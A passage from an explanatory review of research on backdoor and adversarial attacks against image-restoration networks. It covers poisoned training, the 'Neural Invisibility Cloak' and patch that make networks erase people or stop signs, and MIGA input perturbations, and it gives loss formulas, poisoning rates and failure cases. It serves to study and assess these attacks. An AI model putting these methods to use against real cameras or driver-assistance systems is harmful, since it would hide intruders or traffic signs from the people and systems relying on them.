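over a small set of pictures y, with a bound on t that keeps it faint. This resembles the adversarial perturbation described earlier, except that a single pattern has to work for all pictures and steers the output towards a particular one. Backdoor training then reduces the sum of two losses, one for restoring ordinary inputs and one for returning z when the pattern is present. The pattern already pushes the untampered network towards z, which should leave training with less to change.

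The results fit that explanation. With this trigger and the training method that Jiang's team preferred, all five denoisers returned the target with an SSIM above 0.998, and their SSIM on ordinary pictures stayed within about 0.01 of the untampered versions. A small patch in the corner of the 128-pixel inputs also made DPIR return the whole target, so the corner can influence the far side of the picture in that network. But the patch reduced quality on ordinary pictures far more. DPIR's SSIM on them fell from 0.894 to 0.737, and that of another network, ESRGAN, fell from 0.911 to 0.499, drops that a buyer would notice in a standard quality test.

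The network's parameters in effect store the target picture. Jiang and colleagues propose a benign use, in which a sender hides a message in a network as a picture and the recipient retrieves it by supplying the trigger.

However, an attacker cannot place a faint pattern over a camera's whole view, so the method mainly suits software that accepts image files from outside. An attacker in front of a camera needs a physical object as the trigger, and the size limit applies again if the camera's network has a small receptive field.

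### Attackers who control only the data

Jiang and colleagues assume a malicious supplier who runs the training. Yang and colleagues, like Guo and colleagues, assume only that the attacker publishes a poisoned collection of pictures and a developer trains on it. *RefSR-Adv* (2026), which attacks a finished network by altering the reference picture it is given, points out that even contaminating the training data may not be feasible in many real situations.

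When an attacker can contaminate the training data, success depends heavily on the network. Yang and colleagues altered a fifth of the training pairs and put the trigger in the reference picture, which users rarely inspect because it only assists the enlargement. With the best of six triggers, MASA-SR returned a close copy of the target. TTSR, which matches the two pictures differently, never came closer to the target than an SSIM of 0.40. The poisoning did not give TTSR a usable backdoor, but it still reduced the network's normal performance by almost 2 dB.

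One of the six triggers, a uniform shift in colour, failed on MASA-SR too. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the network's ordinary training randomly varies the colours of the training pictures, which may have made the network insensitive to such shifts. In other tests on MASA-SR, altering a tenth of the pairs was enough to plant a backdoor, although some triggered inputs still failed to produce the target.

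Poisoned data of this kind is easy to spot. The training collection had 11,871 pairs, so altering a fifth of them puts about 2,400 copies of one picture among the supposedly clean images. Guo and colleagues set out to remove this giveaway. They leave each clean picture looking almost as it was, but change it slightly so that a second network's internal features for it resemble those of the target picture. In symbols, with φ for those features, they choose the altered picture x′ to minimise

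‖φ(x′) − φ(z)‖², subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

They measured a PSNR of 5.25 dB between the original and a replacement picture of the kind Jiang and colleagues use, an error of roughly 139 grey levels. Their own altered pictures reach 28.97 dB, or about 9 grey levels. The SSIM of these altered pictures is only 0.69, so a careful comparison with the originals would show a difference, but someone looking through a downloaded collection has no originals to compare them with.

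This disguise makes the attack weaker. Guo and colleagues admit that "we cannot generate a complete target image", only one with some of the target's features. They measured success with a classifier trained to recognise such outputs, which was 92.4 per cent accurate in its own test. They report a success rate of zero for untampered networks in all 15 combinations of network and test set. A classifier that errs in nearly 8 per cent of cases could produce those zeros only if it almost never mistook an ordinary picture for a target, so the figures of 81 to 90 per cent call for some caution.

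On ordinary inputs, without a trigger, PSNR fell by at most 0.2 dB, but classifiers that received the enlarged pictures lost between 1.4 and 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. A developer who tested the network together with its downstream model would be more likely to notice something wrong than one who measured only PSNR.

### Targets that follow the input

Song and colleagues use a blurred copy of the input portrait as their target, made by shrinking the portrait to a tenth of its size and enlarging it again. They reject fixed pictures because "conspicuous targets will expose attack samples". When the trigger is present, the network returns the blurred face, which a viewer would probably take for a failed restoration. With this method, the attacker can make a person harder to recognise but cannot choose a different face.

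An attack succeeds if the output is closer, by LPIPS distance, to the blurred portrait than to an untampered network's restoration. The success rate averaged 82 per cent but varied widely between networks. Across four kinds of trigger, it was 96 per cent for VQFR and only 7 per cent for GPEN. GPEN relies on a network pretrained to generate realistic faces, which might make it less likely to output a blurred one, but this can't fully explain the low rate, because GFP-GAN also relies on a pretrained face generator and 91 per cent of the attacks on it succeeded.

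Song and colleagues also designed a new trigger, but in their tests an older one called ISSBA succeeded equally often, did less harm to ordinary restorations and changed the input's quality less. Some of the paper's figures for the loss of image quality are doubtful. The untampered versions of GFP-GAN and CodeFormer have scores that are identical to the last digit, as do those of VQFR and RestoreFormer, probably because of a copying error.

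Jiang and colleagues tried another target that depends on the input, the correctly denoised picture plus a faint pattern that misleads classifiers. They computed the pattern using one classifier and tested the results on three others, which misclassified between 72 and 86 per cent of the triggered pictures. Those classifiers already got about a third of ordinary denoised pictures wrong, so the backdoor may account for only part of these errors. In a similar test, object detectors detected things that weren't there.

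A follow-up attack also removes the trigger. *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* (2026) describes training a network to enlarge pictures faithfully and mislead a classifier at the same time, with experiments on three super-resolution designs. The attacker needs no access to the inputs once the network is in use. As with the denoiser that adds a misleading pattern, the enlarged picture should still look right to a person, but the classifier should mislabel it.

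### A fixed picture in an arbitrary scene

These targets are of little use to an attacker who wants people to believe a false scene. The attacker can choose everything in a stored picture, but the picture doesn't adapt to its surroundings. If it fills the frame, a guard at a monitor sees the view suddenly replaced. If it covers only part of the frame, its edges, lighting and perspective will seldom match the rest. These flaws matter less when only a program processes the output, because software that detects people won't flag a coloured square.

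Zhu and colleagues considered choosing a target that resembles the background but dismissed this as impractical, because the attacker cannot know the exact background when planting the backdoor. A camera fixed on one wall might be an exception, but the light changes through the day and a stored patch would not. The blurred portrait and the faint misleading pattern fit their surroundings because they are built from the input, but neither lets the attacker show a different scene. To hide a person or a sign from a human viewer, the network would have to generate a plausible replacement from the surroundings each time, as inpainting does.

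## How can a network be taught to erase a person or a sign from any background?

Zhu and colleagues trained restoration networks to inpaint, or fill in with plausible background, any part of a picture where a particular fabric appears. When a person wearing a cloak of that fabric walks through the camera's view, the finished picture shows a clean background in their place. They named the attack Neural Invisibility Cloak and presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025.

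The camera never records what lies behind the person, so no network can recover it. Modern inpainting networks, which photo-editing software uses to remove passers-by from pictures, handle this problem well by inferring the missing part from its surroundings. But those networks also receive a binary mask, a second image with the value 1 at every pixel to be filled and 0 everywhere else. A camera's restoration network has no input for a mask, and the attacker cannot add one because the attacker controls the training but not the software that later runs the network. Even with such an input, a separate program would have to find the person in every frame and draw the mask.

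### A fabric that serves as the mask

Zhu and colleagues use the cloak's pattern to mark where the network should inpaint. The pattern repeats over the whole surface, so the network can recognise any small visible piece as cloak. Some copies of the pattern stay in view whatever the wearer's build, distance or posture, and noise is unlikely to spoil them all. A single large emblem would work badly, because it would disappear in a fold or when the wearer turned round.

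The repetition also avoids part of the receptive-field limit on convolutional networks. Every pixel the network has to replace lies on the trigger, so the trigger doesn't have to act at a distance. But the network still needs some background within its receptive field. With a radius of 50 pixels, as in the earlier example, a receptive field centered on the middle of a cloaked figure 90 pixels wide just reaches the scenery on either side. If the figure were 200 pixels wide, the network would have only cloak to the left and right within range for a central strip about 100 pixels across, and so very little information for filling it in.

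To make the altered training pairs, the attacker cuts a cloaked person out of a photograph and pastes the figure into the degraded picture y, but not into its clean counterpart x. With t for the cut-out, m for the mask of its outline and n for the noise, the altered input is

y_t = (1 − m) · y + m · (t + n), where n = y − x.

The training target is still x, which shows the background that the pasted figure covers. The formula adds noise to the cut-out because the network would otherwise learn to recognise the cloak by its lack of noise. The backdoor would then often fail in front of a real camera, where the cloak is as noisy as everything else. The mask is used only during training.

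The clean examples for this backdoor are all genuine pictures, whereas backdoors with a stored target need a false picture among theirs. The attacker deceives the network by pairing each clean picture with an input that contains an extra person. In effect, the network learns to treat the cloak as another kind of degradation. A rain-removal network similarly learns to delete raindrops and fill in what they covered, although a raindrop hides far less than a person does.

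Each altered pair shows the same cloak pasted over a different scene, so memorising one replacement would not reduce the loss. The network does better by continuing whatever surrounds the figure, which is why the result works on backgrounds the attacker has never seen. Pasting also greatly reduces the number of photographs needed. For their first experiments, Zhu and colleagues needed only 52 photographs of the cloaked person, taken from various angles at 5, 10 and 15 metres, and they kept some for testing. Later they filmed 15 clips of the person moving, so that the cloth folded naturally, and used a general-purpose segmentation model to trace the outlines.

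### From a blur to a convincing background

On these altered pairs, the ordinary L1 loss is the sum of two parts:

L_covered = |f(y_t) − x| · m

L_rest = |f(y_t) − x| · (1 − m).

L_covered measures how well the network reconstructs the background behind the cloak. L_rest measures how well it restores everything else, which is what its buyer expects it to do. A figure 60 pixels wide and 170 high takes up about 4 per cent of a 512 by 512 picture, so the covered area would have little effect on a plain average over the whole picture. Separating the two parts lets the trainer give each its own weight.

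Training with these two terms alone removes the person but leaves a blur. Suppose the cloak hides part of a fence. The network can infer from the visible part that the slats continue, but not exactly where each one stands. Because the L1 loss favours the median, the network fills the area with a fairly even tone instead of distinct slats. This leaves a soft smudge in the shape of a person, which in a video would move across the frame as the person walked.

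Zhu and colleagues therefore add two more loss terms, both restricted to the covered area. The first is a perceptual loss, which compares learned features of the output with those of the true picture, much as LPIPS does. Missing texture raises this loss even where the average colour is right.

The second is an adversarial loss, which comes from generative adversarial networks, a method of training one network against another. The second network, called the discriminator, examines the restored picture in patches of 70 by 70 pixels. For each patch it outputs a number D between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the patch is ordinary scenery and not a fill. The two networks train together, with opposite aims:

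- the discriminator minimises −log D on patches away from the cloak and −log(1 − D) on patches where the cloak was;
- the restoration network minimises −log D on the patches where the cloak was.

The restoration network's penalty is about 0.1 if the discriminator gives a filled patch a 90 per cent chance of being ordinary scenery, and about 2.3 if it gives a 10 per cent chance. A blurred patch is easy to tell from sharp surroundings, so the network can reduce this penalty by producing detail. The discriminator's examples of ordinary scenery come from other parts of the same restored picture, which pushes the fill to match its surroundings in sharpness and texture. The attacker discards the discriminator after training.

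The complete loss is

L = L_rest + λ₁ L_covered + λ₂ L_perceptual + λ₃ L_adversarial,

where the λs set how much each term counts. The adversarial term never compares the fill with the true background. It rewards a fence that looks like a fence, even if the slats are in the wrong places.

Zhu and colleagues trained each design with and without the two extra terms and tested each version on 10,000 pictures held back from training. They also ran ordinary inpainting methods on the same task.

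| Method | Parameters (millions) | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloak left in the picture | – | 8.2 | 0.774 | 62.20 |
| Backdoored U-Net, L1 loss only | 7.8 | 21.8 | 0.540 | 2.44 |
| Backdoored U-Net, all terms | 7.8 | 21.2 | 0.464 | 1.05 |
| Backdoored Restormer, L1 loss only | 6.4 | 22.9 | 0.511 | 1.49 |
| Backdoored Restormer, all terms | 6.4 | 21.8 | 0.415 | 0.67 |
| TELEA, a classical inpainting algorithm | – | 21.0 | 0.556 | 2.13 |
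| CoModGAN, an inpainting network | 79.8 | 21.2 | 0.422 | 0.62 |
| Big-LaMa, an inpainting network | 60.0 | 22.7 | 0.335 | 0.41 |

The extra terms lowered FID by 57 per cent for the U-Net and 55 per cent for Restormer, but they also lowered PSNR by 0.6 and 1.1 dB respectively. The fills look more like real scenery but match the actual background less closely. In the earlier example of a pixel at an edge, a sharp guess had twice the squared error of the grey average, which lowers PSNR by 3 dB. The drop here is smaller, probably because a lot of background is sky, wall or road, where there is little to guess.

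With all terms, the backdoored Restormer comes close to CoModGAN, which has more than ten times as many parameters. The comparison is uneven because each side had advantages. The inpainting methods received accurate masks and noise-free pictures, while the backdoored networks had to find the cloak and remove noise themselves. But the backdoored networks had trained on pictures from the same collection as the test and only had to fill gaps shaped like one cloaked person. Big-LaMa still did better than either of them on LPIPS and FID.

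### Effects on ordinary restoration

A buyer would test the network on ordinary pictures. Zhu and colleagues planted the backdoor in both designs for each of their four restoration tasks and compared the eight networks with the untampered versions. On ordinary pictures, average PSNR fell from 28.8 to 28.2 dB and average SSIM from 0.892 to 0.887, while average LPIPS rose from 0.159 to 0.161.

Individual networks varied around these averages. The U-Net for rain removal lost 1.7 dB and the Restormer for haze removal lost 1.5 dB, while two of the Restormers scored slightly higher with the backdoor than without it. Differences between training runs may account for some of this variation. A buyer could detect losses as large as 1.7 or 1.5 dB by comparing the network with a copy of the same network without the backdoor, but buyers usually have no such copy, and the weakened networks still restored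 pictures well.

In the covered area, however, the eight networks averaged 17.3 dB, an error of about 35 grey levels. (The scores in the table above are higher, but they come from different pictures and cut-outs.) Attack scores varied only between 16.3 and 18.4 dB, although ordinary scores ranged from about 20 dB for raw conversion to nearly 34 dB for denoising. Zhu and colleagues explain the narrow range by noting that the cloak hides the same information whatever the task. Being better at removing noise does not give a network more information about what is behind a person.

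### A person walking past the camera

A network trained on pasted figures could learn a shortcut, such as recognising the artificial edge around a cut-out. Footage of a person wearing the real cloak has no such edge, so Zhu and colleagues also tested the denoisers on it. They took training cut-outs from 13 of their 15 clips and kept the other two for the test, in which the cloaked person appears in 960 frames. They used a picture of the same place without the person as the true background, and ran YOLO11X, a widely used object detector, on each frame to look for people.

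| Version | PSNR in the covered area (dB) | LPIPS | Frames in which the detector found a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloak visible | 6.2 | 0.716 | 95.0% |
| U-Net, L1 loss only | 18.3 | 0.559 | 0.5% |
| U-Net, all terms | 17.7 | 0.495 | 0.0% |
| Restormer, L1 loss only | 18.7 | 0.532 | 1.7% |
| Restormer, all terms | 17.6 | 0.456 | 0.0% |

The networks recognised the real cloak, so they hadn't merely learned to spot pasted edges. The two versions trained with all the loss terms hid the person from the detector in every frame, so the 100 per cent success claimed in the paper's introduction holds for those two. The two trained with only the L1 term failed in roughly 5 and 16 frames. In the failure that Zhu and colleagues illustrate, the detector still recognised a person from the blurred outline of an upper body.

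Consecutive frames of a person walking are nearly identical, so the 960 frames are closer to two trials than to 960 for judging how the attack would do in a new place or on another day. The test also used artificial noise, the same Gaussian noise that denoising benchmarks use. Noise from a real sensor in the dark has a different structure, and a network trained for it might recognise the cloak less reliably, or just as well. The raw-conversion networks did work with real sensor data, but Zhu and colleagues did not run the walking test on them.

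The cloak works differently from clothing that attacks the detector. PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You’re Not Human* (2026) describes a patterned shirt by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert that is meant to stop detectors from recognising its wearer as a person. The shirt requires no tampering with the camera, but anyone who looks at the recording can still see the wearer. Zhu and colleagues' cloak hides its wearer from both the detector and human viewers, but only when the camera's images pass through a compromised network. In the unaltered frames, the detection rate was 95 per cent. Any other camera in the area would still record the wearer, and passers-by would still see them.

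### Whether people notice

Zhu and colleagues tested human viewers with a puzzle like those websites use to screen out bots. Each of 89 respondents saw ten grids of nine pictures and had to pick every picture that contained a person. Of the 90 pictures, 36 showed the attack's output, 28 showed the cloaked person unaltered, 15 showed only background and 11 showed someone in ordinary clothes.

Respondents found the cloaked person in 91.5 per cent of the unaltered pictures and in 26.8 per cent of the attack pictures, or about 10 of the 36 attack pictures for a typical respondent. However, a guard who sees several pictures of the same intruder only has to notice one. If the guard had an independent 26.8 per cent chance of spotting the intruder in each of five pictures, he or she would miss all five only about a fifth of the time. Real chances are not independent, because a scene that hides the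 fill well in one picture will probably hide it well in the next.

The respondents then saw ten attack pictures, were told that each contained an invisible person, and rated how hard it was to find where the person was, from 1 (immediately detectable) to 5 (undetectable). More than 80 per cent gave a score of 3 or higher. Zhu and colleagues took this as evidence that people needed significant effort even when forewarned, which is somewhat generous, since a score of 3 meant only "detectable with some effort".

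All of the pictures were stills, but surveillance footage is video. The network makes up the hidden background afresh for every frame, so small differences between successive fills could produce a shimmer that follows the intruder, even if each frame looks fine alone. People are good at noticing motion, but the published study did not measure how often viewers of video would notice. Its results apply better to someone looking through saved images than to a guard watching a live feed, although a tired guard with twenty screens may give each of them less attention than the respondents gave the grids.

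### Where the cloak fails

PSNR and detection rates can both miss a partial failure, such as a sleeve left floating in the air. To catch these cases, Zhu and colleagues devised a measure that they call the inpainting rate. It compares each pixel's colour in the output with two references, the cloak as it would look without noise and the true background. A pixel counts as a failure if it is still close to the cloak's colour and far from the background's. Pixels where cloak and background already look alike are left out of the count. The rate is then

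1 − (failed pixels ÷ counted pixels).

The rate averaged more than 96 per cent over the four versions. A high rate means the cloak's colours have gone, but it doesn't show the replacement is good, because a grey smear would also pass.

In one of the remaining failures, the cloak had opened and the camera caught its inside, which the network left in the picture. The network can also fail when an object hides almost all of a person. When only part of a leg was visible, the network did not remove it completely, presumably because so little of the pattern was in view. Otherwise, the attack still largely worked when a foreground object hid part of the person, and when the researchers changed the indoor lighting with curtains and lamps. They give example pictures for both conditions but no failure rates.

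Shadows and reflections also survive. The network may erase a person standing on a polished floor but leave their reflection. This is probably because the attacker makes the training pairs by pasting in cut-outs, which cast no shadow on the scene behind them. The altered pairs therefore contained no shadows to remove, and the network was not trained to connect a shadow with the cloak. An attacker could try to add artificial shadows to the pairs, but they would have to fit the light in each picture, and their shape changes with the time of day and the ground they fall on. For now, a shadow with nothing casting it is the clearest sign of the attack that an ordinary viewer could spot.

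All of these results come from one team and one cloak design. Zhu and colleagues have published their data and code, but no independent group appears to have reported a replication or direct follow-up as of October 2026.

### With control of the data alone

The results so far assume that the attacker runs the training, which is plausible where camera makers buy their networks from specialists. PetaPixel's *A Look at the ‘World’s First’ Full AI-Based Image Signal Processor* (2026) reports that the Korean firm Chips&Media and the Israeli start-up Visionary.ai are developing an image signal processor that runs entirely as a neural network, which they see as a way to retrain and update a camera's video processing. Nothing suggests that either company has tampered with anything, but a dishonest supplier in that position would have all the access the attack requires.

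Someone who only contributes training data cannot add a perceptual or adversarial loss. The developer will probably train with a plain reconstruction loss, and the erased person will then leave a blur. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by changing the targets. The attacker first trains a network of their own, f_s, with all the loss terms. They run it on the altered inputs and copy its fills into the clean pictures:

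x_t = (1 − m) · x + m · f_s(y_t).

The developer's network now learns to imitate the fills of f_s, which is much easier than predicting the true background. Many backgrounds could lie behind a given figure, and averaging over them causes the blur. Because f_s returns exactly one fill for each input, minimising the reconstruction loss no longer leads to an average. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of copying knowledge distillation.

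Zhu and colleagues tried both methods with 1, 2, 5 and 10 per cent of the training data altered. Even at the lowest rates, the networks recognised the cloak and replaced most of it. More altered data mainly improved the replacement, raising PSNR and lowering LPIPS. As before, distillation considerably improved LPIPS but slightly lowered PSNR. At 5 and 10 per cent, it also hid the person from the detector much more often than the simpler method did. At 1 and 2 per cent, the replacements were poor and detection varied without a clear pattern. An attacker with very little altered data could therefore make the network react to the cloak but could not reliably make the wearer disappear.

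These experiments do not address how easily the altered pairs could be detected. Anyone who compares the two pictures in an altered pair can easily see that a person is present in one and missing from the other. An attacker who alters 1 per cent of a collection of 10,000 pairs leaves 100 such examples. An automatic comparison might find them quickly, since a missing person is a much larger difference than noise.

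The attacker also needs a dataset that includes both the input and the target image for each training pair. Developers of denoisers often download only clean photographs and add the noise themselves, as Zhu and colleagues did. A cloaked person planted in such a photograph would appear in both the input and the target, so the network would learn to keep the person. The method is better suited to datasets for rain removal, haze removal or raw conversion, because these usually come as finished pairs.

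### A small patch that removes a stop sign

A cloak must cover most of the object it hides. That is feasible for an intruder but not for a traffic sign, because passengers would notice a stop sign wrapped in patterned cloth. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a variant, Neural Invisibility Patch, in which a small patch on the sign makes the network remove the whole sign. In their tests, the patch covered 0.6 to 10 per cent of the sign's area.

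Erasing a sign marked with a patch is harder to learn than erasing whatever carries the cloak's pattern, because the network also has to work out how far the sign extends, and stop signs differ in size, wear and viewing angle. The training data therefore includes many different signs, cut out of a large public collection of photographs. A sign with the patch goes into the degraded picture only, so the network learns to remove it. A sign without the patch goes into both the degraded and the clean picture, so the network learns to leave it alone. Without the unpatched signs, the network might delete every stop sign, which someone would soon notice.

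The inpainting rate shows how well the networks kept the two cases apart:

| Version | Inpainting rate with patch | Inpainting rate without patch | PSNR of signs without patch (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, L1 loss only | 99.4% | 1.9% | 29.2 |
| U-Net, all terms | 99.6% | 3.9% | 25.5 |
| Restormer, L1 loss only | 95.9% | 0.6% | 30.2 |
| Restormer, all terms | 99.0% | 0.7% | 29.5 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor does not affect the recognition of ordinary stop signs. The figures for three of the four versions roughly fit this conclusion. But the U-Net trained with all loss terms restored unpatched signs nearly 4 dB less accurately than the one trained with the L1 loss alone, so a careful test on traffic scenes might expose the backdoor.

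The perceptual and adversarial terms again made the fills more realistic, lowering FID by 66 per cent for the U-Net and 59 per cent for Restormer. PSNR fell from 21.5 to 21.1 dB for Restormer but rose by 1 dB for the U-Net, so these terms don't always reduce accuracy as they did with the cloak. YOLO11X missed a substantial share of the patched signs after restoration, but the patch hid signs less reliably than the cloak hid people.

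For a physical test, the team printed 20 pictures of stop signs and a copy of the patch on ordinary paper. They placed the patch by hand on each picture at the centre, at a corner and just outside the sign, for a total of 60 trials.

| Patch position | Sign fully removed | Partly removed | Still fully visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 17 of 20 (85%) | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Corner | 14 of 20 (70%) | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
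| Outside | 9 of 20 (45%) | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

In the training pictures, the patch was always at the centre of the sign, so placing it at a corner or beside the sign tested whether the networks could generalise. They did so surprisingly well. With the patch beside the sign, they still erased the sign completely in nearly half the trials, so an attacker would not need to touch the sign itself. With 20 trials per position, the difference between centre and corner could easily be chance, but the drop for patches outside the sign is probably real, because those were the only trials in which any sign stayed fully visible.

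Zhu and colleagues also show successful examples with an aluminium stop sign. They did not test the patch from a moving car, where the sign starts as a few pixels and grows as the car approaches. The signs in their training data were between 50 and 200 pixels across, but the network would have to remove the sign at every size to keep a driver-assistance system from ever detecting it.

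## Can an untampered network be made to change content through its input alone?

An attacker with no influence over a network's training may still be able to alter its input picture. Researchers have used such alterations to make untampered denoisers return clean pictures whose letters and digits differ from the originals. Evidence that the same methods can change objects is much weaker, and the experiments used digital files rather than scenes in front of a camera.

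### Attacks that only spoil the picture

Early attacks on restoration networks borrowed their methods from attacks on classifiers and simply tried to make the output as bad as possible. In 2022, Yan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Image Denoising*, introduced ObsAtk, which they designed specifically for denoisers. For a noisy picture y with clean version x, the attacker solves this problem:

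choose δ to maximise ‖f(y + δ) − x‖², subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ and mean(δ) = 0.

The bound ρ limits the total size of the change. The condition on the mean rules out a uniform change in brightness, which would increase the measured error without looking like noise. The attack takes small steps along the network's gradient, which measures how each input pixel affects the error. After each step, it subtracts the perturbation's mean from each of its pixels, then scales the result down if it exceeds ρ. Yan and colleagues proved that these two corrections give the nearest perturbation that satisfies both conditions.

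A denoiser trained for noise up to a certain strength might fail simply because the perturbation pushes the total above that limit. To avoid this, the researchers started with weaker random noise. For a total of 15 grey levels with a perturbation of 7, the random noise had a standard deviation of 8. The table gives the PSNR of DnCNN's output in decibels.

| Test pictures | Total noise (grey levels) | Random noise only | With perturbation of 5 levels | With perturbation of 7 levels |
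|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set12 (greyscale) | 15 | 32.78 | 26.91 | 26.25 |
| Set12 (greyscale) | 25 | 30.39 | 24.32 | 22.96 |
| BSD68 (colour) | 15 | 33.98 | 29.31 | 27.84 |
| BSD68 (colour) | 25 | 31.25 | 27.44 | 26.08 |

A fall from 32.78 to 26.25 dB means that the typical error roughly doubled, from about 6 grey levels to about 12. Random noise of the same strength but with a uniform instead of a Gaussian distribution left the score at 32.81 dB, so the damage came from the perturbation's pattern. In the example that Yan and colleagues show, noise remained on a roof and strange contours appeared in the sky, but the picture still showed a roof and a sky.

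The following year, Ning and colleagues published denoising-PGD, a method that searches for the smallest change to the input that lowers output quality by more than a set amount. In their main experiments, they limited the change to about 3 grey levels per pixel. The network removed ordinary Gaussian noise normally, even when it was as strong as the original noise and the perturbation combined.

The loss of more than 4 dB mentioned earlier for DnCNN comes from a single illustrated example. Across the 12 pictures in Set12, DnCNN's average fell only from 29.8 to 29.0 dB. The average for DnCNN-B, a version that works without knowing the noise level, fell from 29.8 to 25.8 dB.

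Perturbations computed for DnCNN also lowered the average scores of other denoisers, by 0.7 dB for FFDNet and DnCNN-B and by 0.9 dB for DPIR, about as much as they lowered DnCNN's own. Ning and colleagues conclude that current denoisers share almost the same set of harmful inputs. Their results with DnCNN-B support this less well. Perturbations computed for it lowered the score of a similar network, RDDCNN-B, by 2.6 dB, but changed the scores of FFDNet, DPIR and two other denoisers by 0.15 dB or less.

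They also examined how exact a harmful perturbation has to be. Around each noisy picture they drew a circle of changes, all of the same size, in the plane that contains the random noise and the computed perturbation. DnCNN's output was bad for changes between about 30 and 150 degrees from the direction of the noise, and the range was nearly the same for every picture in Set12. So a harmful perturbation doesn't have to be exact. But a greyscale picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 dimensions, and a random change lies almost entirely outside any one plane, which may be why ordinary noise seldom has this effect.

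Neither attack lets the attacker control what the output shows. The objective measures only how far the output is from the clean picture, and the easiest way to increase that distance is usually to leave noise in place or add artefacts.

### The three losses of MIGA

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MIGA*, tried to keep the output clean while changing its meaning. The name stands for Mutual Information-Guided Attack. It starts with δ = 0 and adjusts δ step by step to reduce

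L = λ₁ L_small + λ₂ L_reference + λ₃ L_shared,

where the λs are weights. At each step, the attacker runs the denoiser on y + δ, computes the losses and follows their gradients back through the network to the input. The network's parameters stay fixed.

L_small compares the noisy picture before and after the change, both pixel by pixel and through the learned features of an image-recognition network. It is a penalty, so the perturbation can grow larger if the other two losses fall by enough. ObsAtk, by contrast, sets a fixed limit on the perturbation's size.

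L_reference makes the same two comparisons between the denoiser's output and a reference picture, which keeps the output free of visible artefacts. L_reference can also change the content if the attacker chooses a reference that shows something different from the original.

L_shared is meant to reduce the mutual information between the output and the original, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Li and colleagues count only information relevant to the downstream task, because two pictures can share many irrelevant details, such as the colour of the sky when the task is to read a sign. They compute this loss differently depending on whether the attacker has the downstream model.

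### When the attacker has the classifier

Suppose the downstream model is a classifier and C is the correct label. Li and colleagues define the relevant information as

I = H(C | x) − H(C | f(y + δ)).

H is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain the label remains after someone sees the picture. It is 0 when the picture determines the label and about 2.3 when ten labels are equally likely. The clean picture determines the label, so the first term is 0, and reducing I means making the label as uncertain as possible given the output. The true uncertainty is hard to compute, so the attack instead maximises the classifier's cross-entropy, −log p(C), where p(C) is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label.

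This replacement is looser than the attack's name suggests. The paper's proof assumes that the probability taken from the correct label spreads evenly over the wrong ones. With ten equally likely labels, cross-entropy and entropy are both 2.3. If the classifier instead gives one wrong label 99 per cent and splits the remainder evenly, cross-entropy rises to 6.8 but entropy falls to 0.08. The classifier is then confidently wrong, as the attacker wants, yet by the paper's definition the output shares more relevant information with the original. In this setting, MIGA is in effect a standard attack on a classifier, carried out through a denoiser.

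Li and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, with a widely used classifier called ResNet50. These are the results for Restormer:

| Picture given to the classifier | PSNR (dB) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 99.46% |
| Noisy | 17.65 | 83.00% |
| Noisy, then denoised | 22.36 | 89.85% |
| Noisy with perturbation | 17.60 | 70.62% |
| Noisy with perturbation, then denoised | 30.77 | 51.54% |

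Without denoising, the perturbation lowers the classifier's accuracy by 12 percentage points. When the picture passes through Restormer first, accuracy falls by 38 points, roughly three times as much.

MIGA lowered average accuracy after denoising from 86.7 to 37.8 per cent across the four denoisers. I-FGSM, an older attack that only tries to spoil the picture, lowered it to 52.3 per cent, but its outputs had obvious colour distortions and averaged only 15.0 dB, compared with 28.0 dB for MIGA's.

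After denoising, the attacked picture is much closer to the clean one than the unattacked picture is, at 30.77 dB against 22.36 dB. An attack would not normally improve a denoiser's output, but this one used the clean picture as the reference for its optimisation, so the perturbation contains information that the denoiser would never ordinarily receive. An attacker has this information if they add the noise to a clean photograph themselves, but not if they intercept a picture that is already noisy. An interceptor could use the denoiser's ordinary output as the reference instead, as the paper's formal description allows, but the result would probably look no better than ordinary denoising.

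The perturbation changed the input by about 3 grey levels on average. The output's error fell from about 19 grey levels to about 7, so the output must have changed by at least 12, four times as much as the input.

This sensitivity may be partly an effect of the test conditions. Li and colleagues describe the noise as having a variance of 50 in one place and a standard deviation of 50 in another. The noisy pictures' PSNR of 17.65 dB corresponds to an error of about 33 grey levels, which matches neither description. Restormer improves pictures from about 20 dB to nearly 32 dB on the standard benchmark, but in this test it improved them only from 17.65 to 22.36 dB, even without an attack. This suggests that the tested version had not been trained for this noise. A network used outside its training conditions could be easier to manipulate.

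### A wrong label is not a different picture

Li and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy as evidence that the meaning of the pictures changed. In their examples, the classifier took a leopard for a Maltese dog and a truck for a car. But the output differs from a clean photograph of the right object by only about 7 grey levels on average, which is about as close as a good denoiser gets at ordinary noise levels. The high PSNR makes the attack look impressive, but it is also good evidence that the scene content survived. A person would almost certainly still see a leopard.

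An experiment without L_shared supports this reading: with only the other two losses, accuracy was 86 per cent, close to the level without an attack. Pulling the output towards a clean picture of a leopard does not hide the leopard, so the classifier's gradients caused nearly all of the errors in the full attack. Classifiers are known to respond to faint patterns that people ignore, and MIGA makes the denoiser produce such a pattern.

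This may be enough for an automated system, since a camera that sorts vehicles gets the wrong answer whatever a person would have seen. But the error depends on both the denoiser and the classifier, and replacing the classifier might remove it. Showing that the denoiser itself changes the content requires either human viewers, which the study did not include, or a task in which the altered content is plain to see.

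### When the attacker has only an altered picture

The second form of MIGA, for attackers who do not have the downstream model, comes closer to such a task. The attacker edits the clean picture to show a different word or object and uses the result, x_alt, as the reference, so L_reference pulls the output towards the false content.

For L_shared, Li and colleagues train a separate network T to score how much two pictures have in common. Its training examples pair each original x with an ordinary denoised version, which should score high, and with the edited version, which should score low. The training loss is

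−log( e^T(x, f(y)) / (e^T(x, f(y)) + e^T(x, x_alt)) ),

which is close to 0 when the first score is much higher than the second. During the attack, T stays fixed and the optimiser changes δ to lower T(x, f(y + δ)), so that the output resembles the original less in the respects that T has learned to notice. The attacker doesn't need to know which program will later process the picture, but still has to decide what it should show.

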